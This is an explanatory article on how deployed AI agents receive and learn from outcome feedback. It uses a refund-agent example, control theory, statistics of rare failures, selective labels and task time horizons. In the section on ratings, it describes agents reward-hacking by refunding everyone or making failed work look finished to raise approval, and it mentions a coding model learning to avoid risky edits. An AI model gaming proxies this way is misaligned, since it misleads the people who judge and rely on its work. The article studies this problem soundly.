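# Feedback and Learning from Outcomes in Deployed AI Agents

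## What it means for an agent to get feedback and to learn from it

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on what it observes. Businesses use agents to write software, do research, operate websites and deal with customers, often with little supervision. Outcome feedback is information about whether the work achieved what somebody wanted, and it arrives after an action or after the whole task. An agent learns from outcome feedback when that information changes how it handles later tasks.

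Agents don't get feedback or learn from it by default. Ordinary business produces plenty of outcome feedback, such as when a customer accepts a solution, a colleague rewrites a draft, or a compliance check fails. But Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem point out in *Learning on the Job* (2026) that current agents use almost none of it. An agent that works out how to handle a difficult request today has to start over when the same request comes back tomorrow.

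### One refund, from request to closed ticket

An online shop might have a customer-service agent that can grant refunds. A customer writes that her coffee grinder arrived with a cracked jar and asks for her $62 back. The agent verifies her identity with one tool and uses another to look up the order, which was delivered nine days ago. It searches the shop's refund rules and finds that damaged goods qualify for a refund for thirty days. It then calls the payment tool, reads the reply "refund processed", sends a confirmation and closes the ticket.

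But the customer had also disputed the charge with her card issuer a week earlier, and the agent has no tool that shows disputes. Three weeks after the refund, the issuer decides in her favour and takes the $62 back from the shop, which has now paid her twice.

The *model* is the large language model that reads the conversation so far and produces the next message or tool call. Its *weights* are the numbers that training sets and that determine its behaviour. The *harness* is everything around the model that shapes the agent: the shop's instructions, any memory, the tools, and the control code that passes each tool's reply back to the model. An *episode* is one attempt at a task, from request to end. Here the episode ended when the ticket closed, weeks before anyone could tell that the refund was a mistake.

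Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes what an agent reports from what happened. A flight-booking agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. For a refund task, the guide suggests checking that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than 100, sent a confirmation, and left the ticket resolved and the refund processed. The grinder refund would pass all of these checks. A database entry is better evidence than the agent's closing message, but it is still only indirect evidence of how a refund affects the shop's finances.

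The term *policy* comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a score. A policy is the rule, usually a model, that determines what the agent does next based on what it has seen. It is separate from the shop's refund rules. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) defines a policy as a map from the agent's compressed record of its history to a probability for each possible action. If the customer is verified, the item is damaged and the delivery was recent, the refund agent's policy might assign a 95% probability to paying at once and 5% to asking for a photograph.

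For agents built on language models, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Agentic Evolution is the Path to Evolving LLMs*, split the policy in two:

π = (π_θ, π_S)

θ stands for the weights and S for everything else that persists between episodes, such as tools, code and memories. Changing either one changes what the agent does. If the shop adds "ask whether the customer has disputed the charge" to the instructions, the agent has a different policy with the same weights.

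*Reward* is the number a training process assigns to behaviour and tries to increase. A developer who trains the refund agent on simulated customers might give 1 to a conversation that leaves the right entries in the database and 0 to any other. The developer might instead use the customer's rating, which is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the outcome the developer wants. Training could then push the agent towards refunding everyone who complains. That would be *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward without serving its purpose. Once the agent is deployed, the shop may record ratings, reversals and complaints, but they act as reward only if someone uses them in training.

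### Three loops

When people say that an agent "gets feedback", they may mean any of three processes.

While the agent works, it receives *in-task observations*, such as tool results, error messages and the customer's replies. If the payment tool returns an error showing that the card has expired, the agent can offer store credit.

Outcome feedback may arrive after the episode, as the card issuer's notice did. Feedback is a *verdict* if it contains only a judgment, such as "this refund was wrong", and a *correction* if it also includes what the agent should have done, such as "ask about disputes before paying".

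Finally, the refund agent's weights or harness may change, so that the next customer with an open dispute is treated differently. An agent whose model or harness changes as a result of its own episodes is a *learning agent*. Without such a change, the refund agent is a *fixed agent*, however much feedback the shop records.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, drew this distinction in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). He wrote that feedback means controlling a machine by its "actual performance rather than its expected performance". In his example, the door on a lift landing must open because the lift has arrived. If it opened because someone had sent the lift there, a passenger might step into an empty shaft. Wiener reserved the word "learning" for cases where information about the machine's performance can change "the general method and pattern of performance".

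Control engineers call a heater on a timer *open-loop*. It runs from six to eight every morning, even on a warm day or with the window open, because the room's temperature has no effect on it. A heater with a thermostat is *closed-loop* because the thermostat measures the room's temperature and switches the heater on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. The *Introduction* on FBSwiki, the online companion to a standard control textbook, distinguishes the two by how their parts are connected. In a closed loop, the heater affects the room and the room affects the heater. If either link is cut, the loop is open.

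Within the grinder conversation, the refund agent behaves like the thermostat, since every tool reply affects its next step. Across conversations, it behaves like the timer. Even if it has processed a thousand refunds and forty were double payments, it will meet the next customer with the same policy it had on its first day. Most agents now in use are closed-loop within a task and open-loop across tasks. According to *Beyond Outcome Feedback* (2026), whatever an agent picks up from its environment is usually tied to the current episode and then lost. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) calls adaptation within an episode "intra-test-time evolution" and adaptation from one episode to later ones "inter-test-time evolution".

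Engineers have also built machines with both loops. In Bernhardsson and Åström's lecture slides, *Adaptive Control*, an adaptive controller has the regular feedback loop and a second loop that adjusts the controller's own parameters. A thermostat of this kind would learn to switch off earlier if the room always overshot by two degrees. According to the slides, engineers flew early adaptive schemes for aircraft before they had any analysis of them, and some of the flight tests ended in disaster. Feedback can make a system unstable, and it carries sensor noise into the system's behaviour. Similarly, if a learning agent receives wrong reports of outcomes, the errors enter its later work.

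An experiment by Tablan and colleagues separates the three processes. Their agent handled 97 banking requests from simulated customers, four times each. During a conversation, it had only its tools and the customer's messages. When the conversation ended, it received either a one-bit verdict or, after a failure, the verdict and the correct sequence of actions. It could write a lesson to its memory only after receiving this feedback. The harness discarded anything the agent tried to save mid-conversation, to keep confident mistakes out of memory.

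The comparison agent used the same model and could search the same 700 or so bank documents, but it kept nothing between attempts. It reacted to every tool result in every conversation, yet its success rate stayed flat over the four rounds. With Mistral Large as the model, verdicts raised the success rate to 1.6 times that baseline and corrections raised it to 2.6 times. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5, corrections raised it from 24.8% to 39.7%. The conditions were favourable because the same requests came back and the benchmark's feedback was almost perfectly reliable.

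### Seeing the outcome, and changing because of it

Agents differ in whether the outcome is observed and whether anything changes because of it. These two distinctions sort agents more reliably than the word "feedback" does. The refund agent can fall into any of the four resulting groups.

| | Nothing in the agent changes | Something in the agent changes |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome observed | The finance team logs the double payment. The agent goes on refunding as before. | The issuer's notice becomes a rule in the agent's memory, and the agent asks the next customer about disputes. |
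| Outcome not observed | The ticket closes and nobody looks at it again. | The agent rereads its own conversation, judges it a success and saves the lesson "refund damaged goods at once". |

The top left cell is easy to overlook. For example, a shop can know exactly how much double refunds cost it each month while its agent keeps granting them.

In the bottom right cell, the agent changes even though nobody saw the outcome, so the change must be based on something else, often the agent's judgment of its own work. *ReasoningBank* (2025), a method for giving agents a memory of lessons, works this way. *Routed Continual Learning* (2026) gives the instructions for one version. The model receives the request and the visible record of its attempt, but not the true result. It declares success or failure with a short reason, and the same model then extracts a lesson to store. In the grinder refund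 case, the model would almost certainly declare success, because the dispute does not appear in the record, and the agent's mistaken habit would be reinforced.

In *ReasoningBank*, the model's judgments matched the true result 72.7% of the time. The method tolerated a fair amount of error, although true labels gave the best results. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) found worse errors on simulated shopping websites, where 52.9% of the memories labelled as successes with Gemini, and 59.5% with GPT, came from failed attempts.

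An agent can also change without anyone, including itself, judging its work. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked six models to improve skill documents, which are short files of expert instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Each model rewrote each document thirty times without seeing a task or a result. On the SkillsBench tests, the average pass rate fell by 7.1 percentage points after one rewrite and by 14.6 after thirty. On a set of logic questions, accuracy fell from 86.2% to 71.4%, about what the models scored with no document.

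The researchers traced much of the loss to points that the rewriting dropped. They had each model write ten documents on the same topic from scratch and checked which of the expert's points appeared in them. Points that appeared in all ten survived the thirty rewrites 84.2% of the time, compared with 23.1% for points that appeared in none. The models tended to keep what they would have written anyway, so an unusual line about card disputes in the refund agent's instructions would likely be lost early.

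An agent that isn't shown outcomes may still learn something useful. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) tested the same learning agent on eight physical tasks, such as loading a dishwasher and tightening a nut, once with the official result shown after each episode and once without. Mean success was 73.8% with results and 65.0% without. The difference came entirely from the four tasks whose layout varied, where success was 95.0% with results and 77.5% without. On the four high-precision tasks, success was 52.5% in both conditions. Each condition had only one run of twenty scenes per task, so the figures for single tasks are weak evidence.

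### Who runs the loop

A learning loop can also run through people. In a *developer-run loop*, engineers collect the refund agent's logs, look for patterns in the failures and change the instructions or retrain the model. They then rerun a set of stored cases, called *regression tests*, to see whether something that used to work still does, and release a new version. In an *automatic loop*, the update happens without them. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) treats this "locus of autonomy" as the defining feature of a self-evolving agent, and gives less importance to the training technique. Lin and colleagues write the update in a form that covers both cases:

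π(t+1) = F(π(t), Obs(1…t))

The update process F produces the next policy from the current one and everything observed in episodes 1 to t. In a developer-run loop, F includes a team of engineers and a release schedule. In an automatic loop, F is software, which may change the agent's memory and instructions or its weights.

Developers usually train a model, freeze it and deploy it, a practice Behdin and colleagues call "train-then-fix". They retrain the model when its performance falls below a threshold they have set. The decline comes partly from *drift*, change over time in the tasks, tools, rules or users that an agent meets. Developers freeze models mainly because retraining is burdensome. *Memento-Skills* (2026) attributes the prevalence of frozen models to the expense and complexity of constant retraining, and Tablan and colleagues add that every change to the weights risks erasing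 old abilities and requires new safety checks.

Behdin and colleagues accept that regular retraining is a form of learning. Over a year, a line of releases does learn, even if each release is a fixed agent. They object that people decide when and how the change happens, which limits it to what people notice. The boundary between a series of fixed releases and an agent that learns is also not sharp. Cursor Tab, a code-completion tool that handles over 400 million requests a day, goes from releasing a model to collecting the data for its next update in one and a half to two hours, which is too short for any team to read the logs.

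An automatic loop could update the refund agent months sooner than an engineer would. Suppose the card issuer's notice arrives in April. An engineer may spot the pattern in May and release a new instruction in June, and until then the shop pays twice in every such case. An automatic loop could write the rule into the agent's memory the same afternoon the notice arrives. But if the notice was a mistake, the wrong rule would take effect just as quickly, before anyone had read it.

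## What counts as an outcome signal, and how far it can be trusted

The card issuer's notice is one of several signals the shop could use to judge the grinder refund. Another is an *automatic check*, a program that compares the result with a rule or a known answer. The shop's check might confirm that the payment system recorded exactly one $62 refund for the right order. Tablan and colleagues used such a check in their banking experiment, where a task succeeded only if the final database matched a version worked out in advance.

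A check of this kind produces a verdict automatically. In a live business, people also give verdicts, such as a reviewer who signs off on the refund or a customer who confirms that her problem is solved. A supervisor might write a correction in a note on the reopened ticket. A *user rating* is the score or thumbs-up the customer gives when the chat ends.

*Later behaviour* is what people do afterwards, without anyone asking for their opinion. For example, the customer writes again about the same order, or a colleague sends the agent's draft unedited. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor judges new versions of Composer, its coding model, partly by whether the model's edits stay in the codebase and whether users send a dissatisfied follow-up. A *business result* is a change in something the shop ultimately cares about, such as the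 cost of refunds or the number of customers who come back.

All of these signals have faults. A signal may measure a proxy for the outcome, come late, or be noisy, meaning it varies for reasons unrelated to the agent's work. It may also be missing for actions the agent did not take, or impossible to trace to one step among many. The table gives a rough judgment of these faults for the refund agent.

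| Signal | Proxy? | Late? | Noisy? | Missing for actions not taken? | Hard to trace to a step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | Yes, it ignores disputes and fraud | No, it takes seconds | Hardly | Yes, it cannot show whether a refused claim was genuine | No, if it runs after each step |
| Verdict from a reviewer | Somewhat, since reviewers see only the file | Days or weeks | Somewhat, since reviewers disagree | Yes, unless reviewers also investigate refusals | Yes |
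| Correction | As for a verdict | Days or weeks | As for a verdict | Partly, since it names an alternative that nobody has tried | Much less |
| User rating | Strongly | Minutes | Very, and few customers respond | Yes | Yes |
| Later behaviour | Somewhat, since silent customers may have given up | Hours to weeks | Very | Yes | Yes |
| Business result | Least | Weeks to months | Extremely, for any single refund | Yes | Most of all |

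The signals closest to the shop's purpose tend to arrive last. Jackson and colleagues expect delays to grow as agents take on longer tasks. Composer's users now respond within an hour of a suggested edit, but someone who leaves an agent working in the background may check on it only every few hours. Feedback will then be rarer but clearer, because the user is judging finished work.

### How approval can rise while success stays the same

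Suppose the refund agent truly succeeds in 70% of its cases. Customers approve 95% of the successes. They also approve 40% of the failures, because a polite confirmation looks the same whether or not the agent did the right thing. The approval rate is then

0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.665 + 0.120 = 78.5%

Now suppose the agent gets better only at making failures look finished. It writes warmer messages and closes tickets with more confidence, and customers approve 70% of the failures:

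0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.665 + 0.210 = 87.5%

Approval has risen by nine points, but the agent solves no more cases than before. A manager who assumed that customers still judged as they used to would infer from the 87.5% approval rate that the success rate had reached 86%. Engineers who search the bad ratings for problems also find half as many as before, because customers now complain about 9 failures in every hundred cases instead of 18, although there are still 30.

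Training on ratings would reward an agent for making failed work look finished, which raises the chance of approval from 40% to 70%. Turning the failure into a success raises it to 95%, but the agent may learn the cosmetic change first if it is much easier to find.

The shop can catch the problem by investigating a random sample of approved cases. The failure rate among them rises from about 15% before the change to 24% after it. A few hundred investigations would usually be enough to show the difference, although each one takes staff time and some must wait until card disputes are resolved.

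### Small samples and rare failures

Noise is the easiest fault to fix because it averages out over enough episodes, though the number needed can be large. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer's training signal is noisy and shows progress only over large batches. In a test of two versions on live users, the new version's edits persisted 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. Cursor has enough traffic to detect effects this small. If the refund agent's approval rate rose from 78.5% to 80.5%, the shop would need roughly 6,500 rated cases under each version for an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, warns that even success rates as far apart as 60% and 70% may differ by chance alone when each is based on 20 trials.

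Rare failures call for a different calculation. Suppose the agent has granted 300 refunds and the shop has found no double payments. If the true rate of double payments is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For 300 cases, it gives an upper limit of 1%. A shop that makes 10,000 refunds a month could therefore be paying 100 of them twice, even with a clean record of 300 cases. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the shop would need 3,000 clean cases.

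Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who might assume an operation was safe because they had not yet seen a disastrous complication. The rule also applies to agents. The plan for *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that act on networks, includes a few hundred runs in each condition where the goal is to show that the agent causes damage less than 1% of the time.

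The rule's assumptions often don't hold for deployed agents. *Physical AI* notes that robot trials may be correlated, for example because they share a setup or an operator, and that the bound does not apply if conditions change. Similarly, 300 refunds from one sale week, mostly for the same faulty kettle, amount to far fewer than 300 independent tests. The rule also assumes that any failure would have been discovered by now. If card disputes take three weeks, two weeks of refunds without a reversal provide no evidence about double payments.

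### Actions the agent did not take

Suppose an agent refuses to refund a customer who says her parcel never arrived. If it had paid, the shop might have found out later that the courier had a signature, or that she had made the same claim at four other shops. After a refusal, nobody has much reason to investigate. She may send an angry email, but honest and dishonest customers both do that, so the email is little help in judging whether the refusal was right.

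Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* and illustrated it with bail. If a judge jails a defendant, the court never learns whether he would have returned for his hearing. Judges release the people they consider safe, so the known outcomes do not come from a random sample of defendants. A model that predicts well for released defendants may predict badly for jailed ones.

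Their method, *contraction*, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. An analyst starts with the defendants whom a lenient judge released and uses the model to choose more of them to detain, until the release rate matches a stricter judge's. The analyst then compares the share of the remaining defendants who failed to appear with the share among those the stricter judge released. The method can test a model only on people whom some judge released. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the same limit when he advised a company that made small loans. Repayment records showed whether the model or the loan officers were right about loans that the officers had made and the model would have refused, but there were no such records for applicants the officers had turned down.

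D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues that measures how much remains unknown. When an analyst compares a new system with one existing system, the possible values for the difference in their error costs span a range of width

(1 + ℓ) × P(existing system refuses and new system accepts)

where ℓ is the cost of wrongly refusing someone divided by the cost of wrongly accepting someone. Suppose staff refuse 8% of all claims that a new refund agent would pay, and both kinds of error cost the same. If all those claims are false, the new agent makes eight more errors than the staff per hundred claims. If all are genuine, it makes eight fewer. The width is 16 points, and collecting more records from the same staff does not shrink it. A randomised trial of two live systems can, because each system may accept cases that the other would have refused.

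The direct remedy is to try the alternative, which researchers call *exploration*. The shop could pay a random 2% of the small claims that its agent would normally refuse, and investigate them. With 5,000 refusals a month and an average claim of $40, it would pay 100 claims and at most $4,000 a month, plus the cost of the investigations. Some of the money will go to people who lied. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) includes such losses in the objective, so the gains from a learned rule have to cover the losses made in learning it.

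*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) compared two algorithms for choosing which applicants a large company should interview. One picked the applicants with the best predicted chance of being hired. The other explored by adding a bonus for uncertainty, so that of two applicants with equal predictions it preferred the one it knew less about. The paper estimates that exploration lowered the share of selected applicants the company would have hired from 32% to 27%, still well above the 10% for those its recruiters selected.

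Black and Hispanic applicants made up 24.3% of the exploring algorithm's choices, compared with 4.2% of the other algorithm's and 9.4% of the recruiters'. The hiring estimates also have a selective-labels problem, because nobody knows how applicants who weren't interviewed would have done. Li and colleagues estimated those results from similar applicants who were interviewed. This is reasonable if recruiters had little information beyond the résumé, and a separate comparison of lenient and strict recruiters supported that assumption.

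Exploration is better suited to small refunds than to bail decisions, where a wrong release can hurt someone. But a signal that covers only the actions an agent takes can reward inaction. Composer, for instance, learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it did not write.

### Which step caused the result

The issuer's notice identifies the order but not the mistake. In the grinder case, every step the agent took followed the shop's rules. The refund went wrong because of a question the agent never asked, and that question isn't in the record.

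Working out which steps produced a result is called *credit assignment*. A verdict gives one bit of information about the whole episode. Even in the best case, it takes five yes-or-no answers to identify the faulty step among 32 that are equally likely to be at fault, and verdicts on unrelated conversations narrow down the cause much less than that.

A correction makes it easier to find where the agent went wrong, because someone can compare what it did with what it should have done. Tablan and colleagues automated this comparison. After a failure, their harness listed the differences between the agent's actions and the correct sequence. After a success, it listed the actions that had changed the database, so that the agent would not simply credit its last action. When the agent was told only that it had failed, the harness let it record what to avoid but not what to do instead, because there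 was no evidence for any particular alternative.

Business results are the hardest to trace to individual decisions, because one episode can affect the next. Behdin and colleagues discuss the ride company Lyft, which in 2021 began using a system that learns from live results how to match drivers with passengers. Every match moves a driver across the city and changes which matches are possible afterwards, so a long wait may be due to a decision about another passenger. Lyft tested the policy as a whole with switchback experiments, which alternate between the old and new systems over time. The new system brought in more than $30 million in extra revenue a year, which is a good reason to keep the policy but doesn't show which matches were good.

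The shop could avoid the problem by having the agent ask about disputes in a random half of its conversations and behave the same otherwise. Any difference in double payments beyond chance would then come from the question.

### Kind and wicked environments

Decision researchers had earlier faced similar problems with human experts. In 2001, Robin Hogarth introduced the terms *kind* and *wicked* for learning environments. Feedback in a kind environment is accurate and plentiful and links each outcome to the action behind it, while feedback in a wicked one is poor, misleading or absent. He illustrated wicked environments with a New York physician of the early twentieth century who was famous for spotting typhoid before anyone else could. The physician felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was infecting them and making his own predictions come true.

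*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) makes the idea more precise by comparing the cases a person learns from with the cases where they later apply the lesson. The environment is kind if the two match except for random error, and wicked if they differ systematically. In a wicked environment, a larger sample might not help. Noise is therefore a milder fault than the others, although a kind environment with enough noise can still be harder to predict than some wicked ones.

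The refund agent could meet several of their wicked cases. It doesn't see the outcomes of claims it refuses. Its customers may change, for instance when a fraud ring discovers the shop, while it still relies on what it learned from the old ones. It could also repeat the physician's mistake. Suppose it demands three documents from anyone it finds suspicious, and many honest people give up. If it counts abandoned claims as false, its suspicions will seem correct. Hogarth and colleagues also describe the "hot stove" effect, in which people avoid whatever once went badly and so never find out that it usually goes well. After one fraudulent claim for a broken lamp, an agent might stop refunding lamps and never learn that most such claims are honest.

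In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) asked when experience produces real skill. Kahneman was known for documenting errors of judgment, and Klein for studying experts, such as fire commanders, who judge well under pressure. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They concluded that skill requires an environment of high *validity*, meaning stable relationships between the cues a person can notice and what happens next. It also requires prolonged practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback. An environment can have high validity even when individual outcomes are uncertain. Poker does, because good bets make money over time even though many of them lose.

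They also found that people are often skilled at some parts of their job but not others. An auditor may be expert at checking accounts receivable but poor at detecting fraud. Confidence is little help in identifying which judgments are skilled, because people can feel equally sure with or without the relevant skill.

Kahneman and Klein were writing about human intuition, but their conditions are still a useful test for an agent's job, because no learner can extract a relationship that isn't there or correct a mistake that never shows up in its feedback. Software does have advantages over people. It can handle more cases in a week than a person sees in a career, and it can apply a weak cue consistently. Kahneman and Klein accept that algorithms can beat people where cues are weak, though with limited accuracy.

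Fixing code with tests comes close to a kind environment. The tests run in seconds or minutes and give the same result each time, unless some are flaky. The agent can easily see the outcomes of alternatives by restoring the original code and trying another fix, and it can rerun the tests after each edit to find the one that broke something. The main weakness is that passing tests is only a proxy for good code. Code can pass every test and still be insecure, or so tangled that the next programmer discards it. Whether an edit survives in the codebase reflects some of what the tests miss, but it is a slower and noisier signal.

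Customer service is a mixed case. If a customer asks where her parcel is, the agent can check its answer against the courier's records at once. Refund decisions probably have useful cues too, such as delivery scans, photographs and earlier disputes, so the environment may have fairly high validity. The feedback is weaker, because ratings reward appearances, disputes take weeks and nobody investigates refusals. A shop can improve it by matching each reversal to the ticket that caused it and auditing a random sample of both payments and refusals. Hogarth and colleagues recommend this general approach of deliberately building kinder environments, and they found that people made quite accurate probability judgments after learning from simulated outcomes.

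Investment advice fails the test when it involves picking stocks. Kahneman and Klein treat the future price of an individual stock as close to unpredictable, because the current price would already reflect any useful public information. Suppose a skilled agent's portfolio beat the market by an average of two percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of ten points. It would take about a hundred years of returns for that average to be two standard errors above zero. Client ratings would arrive much sooner, but they would mostly follow the market. The agent could learn almost nothing from these outcomes, even though fewer are missing than in customer service, because anyone can look up the price of a stock that the agent did not recommend.

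Other parts of the same job are more predictable. An agent can learn to find lower fees, apply tax rules correctly and notice when a portfolio is riskier than the client agreed to, and someone can check that work within days. Kahneman and Klein make a similar distinction for human analysts, who may be good at judging whether a company will do well but have no skill at judging whether its stock is underpriced.

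## Errors within a single task, and checks that stand in for outcomes

Poor outcome feedback would matter less if agents reliably got each task right without it. Agents can often find and repair a mistake before a task ends, but a common argument about long tasks overlooks this. The argument, which describes some tasks well, holds that every step might go wrong and the agent can't see its errors as they accumulate, so a long enough task is almost certain to fail.

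### Small errors over many steps

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent of one another, and any error ruins the task. Its chance of completing 100 steps is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around. If accuracy per step is p, the number of steps an agent can complete with success rate s is

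H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With a 99% success rate per step, the agent has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and raising the rate to 99.9% extends that to 693. An improvement that is barely noticeable on a short test can therefore make tasks ten times as long feasible.

The formula leaves out repair. If the agent notices and fixes 90% of its errors, only one step in a thousand goes wrong for good, and its chance of completing 100 steps is

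0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

Repair can also make results worse. Suppose the agent still catches 90% of its errors but "corrects" 1% of its good steps into bad ones. Accuracy per step is then 98.91%, and success over 100 steps falls to 33%, slightly worse than with no checking. Because good steps vastly outnumber bad ones, wrongly changing even a small fraction of them can add more errors than the check removes.

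A second check helps only if it finds errors that the first one misses. Two independent checks that each catch 90% of errors would raise success over 100 steps to 99%, but if both miss the same errors, success stays at 90%. For example, the refund agent would not find the card dispute by rereading the grinder conversation.

### How one mistake leads to another

An agent's mistake changes the situation it faces next, so its errors are often not independent. Researchers encountered this problem in imitation learning, where a policy learns by copying an expert's actions. An expert driver who never leaves the lane gives the learner no examples of steering back into it. If the learner drifts out, it faces a situation its training didn't cover and is likely to make more mistakes.

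Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved in earlier work. If the learner errs with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, then over T steps

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Here J(π) is the learner's expected total cost, J(π*) is the expert's, and each step costs at most 1. The square appears because the learner has T chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake can raise the cost of up to T steps. Some problems reach this worst case.

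Their own method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), lets the learner act and then asks the expert what to do in each situation the learner reached. It adds those answers to the training data, retrains the policy and repeats. With enough rounds and data, the bound becomes, apart from a constant,

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

The error rate ε is now measured in situations the learner itself gets into, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If ε is 0.1% and u is 1, the first bound on the extra cost over 100 steps is 10 and the second is 0.1. Over 200 steps, the bounds are 40 and 0.2.

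The linear bound depends on mistakes being recoverable. The value of u is small if the expert can get back on course within a few steps, but it may be as large as T if nobody can undo the mistake, and then the guarantee is no better than before. DAgger's expert gives corrections only during training, so an agent can practice recovering from mistakes before deployment.

Sinha and colleagues gave language models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly every model got the first turn right. But even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors by turn 15, which corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95% per turn.

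Accuracy also fell as the run went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the worse the model did at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to whatever total it already had, so the decline was not just the result of carrying old errors forward. They call this effect *self-conditioning*. Language models learn to produce likely continuations of text, and after a record full of mistakes, another mistake is likely. Models with over 200 billion weights did well after a long history of correct answers but still did worse after a history of errors.

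Qwen3 models with thinking switched on, which reason at length before answering, did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to aim at success instead of continuing the pattern, or that leaving their earlier reasoning out of the history helped. Removing old turns also helped the models with thinking switched off, and a harness can do this for any agent.

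### What an agent can see of its own errors

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) found that when models of the time were asked to check their own work without outside feedback, they struggled to fix their reasoning and sometimes changed right answers to wrong ones.

Later models recover better from their own mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) attributes the growing length of the tasks that agents complete mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with improved reasoning and tool use. The results for Qwen3's thinking mode also suggest this improvement. But Sinha and colleagues found that prompting a model to verify its answers only partly removed self-conditioning. Judging finished attempts also remains difficult, since the model in *ReasoningBank*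 often misjudged them.

Better reasoning helps only when there is evidence to reason about. If the refund agent types the wrong order number, the payment tool returns an error and the agent can try again. If it misreads the delivery date, it may catch the error by rereading the order. But nothing in the grinder conversation shows the dispute, so a stronger model would make the same mistake there unless it asked.

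### The half-life of an agent

Steps are hard to count in real work, so METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a task by how long a skilled person needs to do it. It runs each agent on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve of success against human time. The *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the agent's predicted success rate is 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the agent's working time, which is typically several times shorter than a person's. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

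The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation of such curves. In Ord (2025), *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing in every further minute of human work. Statisticians call this a constant *hazard*. It produces the same curve as radioactive decay, with the 50% horizon as the half-life, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. If h is the 50% horizon, the horizon for any other success rate p is

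t = h × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

For a half-life of 27 hours, Ord's formula gives horizons of 8.7 hours at 80% success, 4.1 hours at 90% and about 23.5 minutes at 99%. The critic Gary Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph based on 50% success does not address reliability. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the rate that Kinniment and colleagues report, Ord's formula implies that the 99% horizon reaches any given length about 22 months after the 50% horizon does.

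Nobody has measured a 99% horizon to test this. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. But there are measurements at 80%. Ord gives the 50% and 80% horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's figures for GPT-5. For Claude Mythos Preview, Marcus gives a 50% horizon of about 16 hours, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives an 80% horizon of 4 hours.

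| Agent | Measured 50% horizon | 80% horizon from Ord's formula | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 16 hours | about 5 hours | about 4 hours |

The formula's estimates are too optimistic in all three cases. If the 27-hour horizon shrinks in the same proportion as those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5, the corresponding 80% horizon is between five and seven hours.

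The horizons are uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplied every human time by the same factor would not change the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons, so it could not explain the gap between them in the table.

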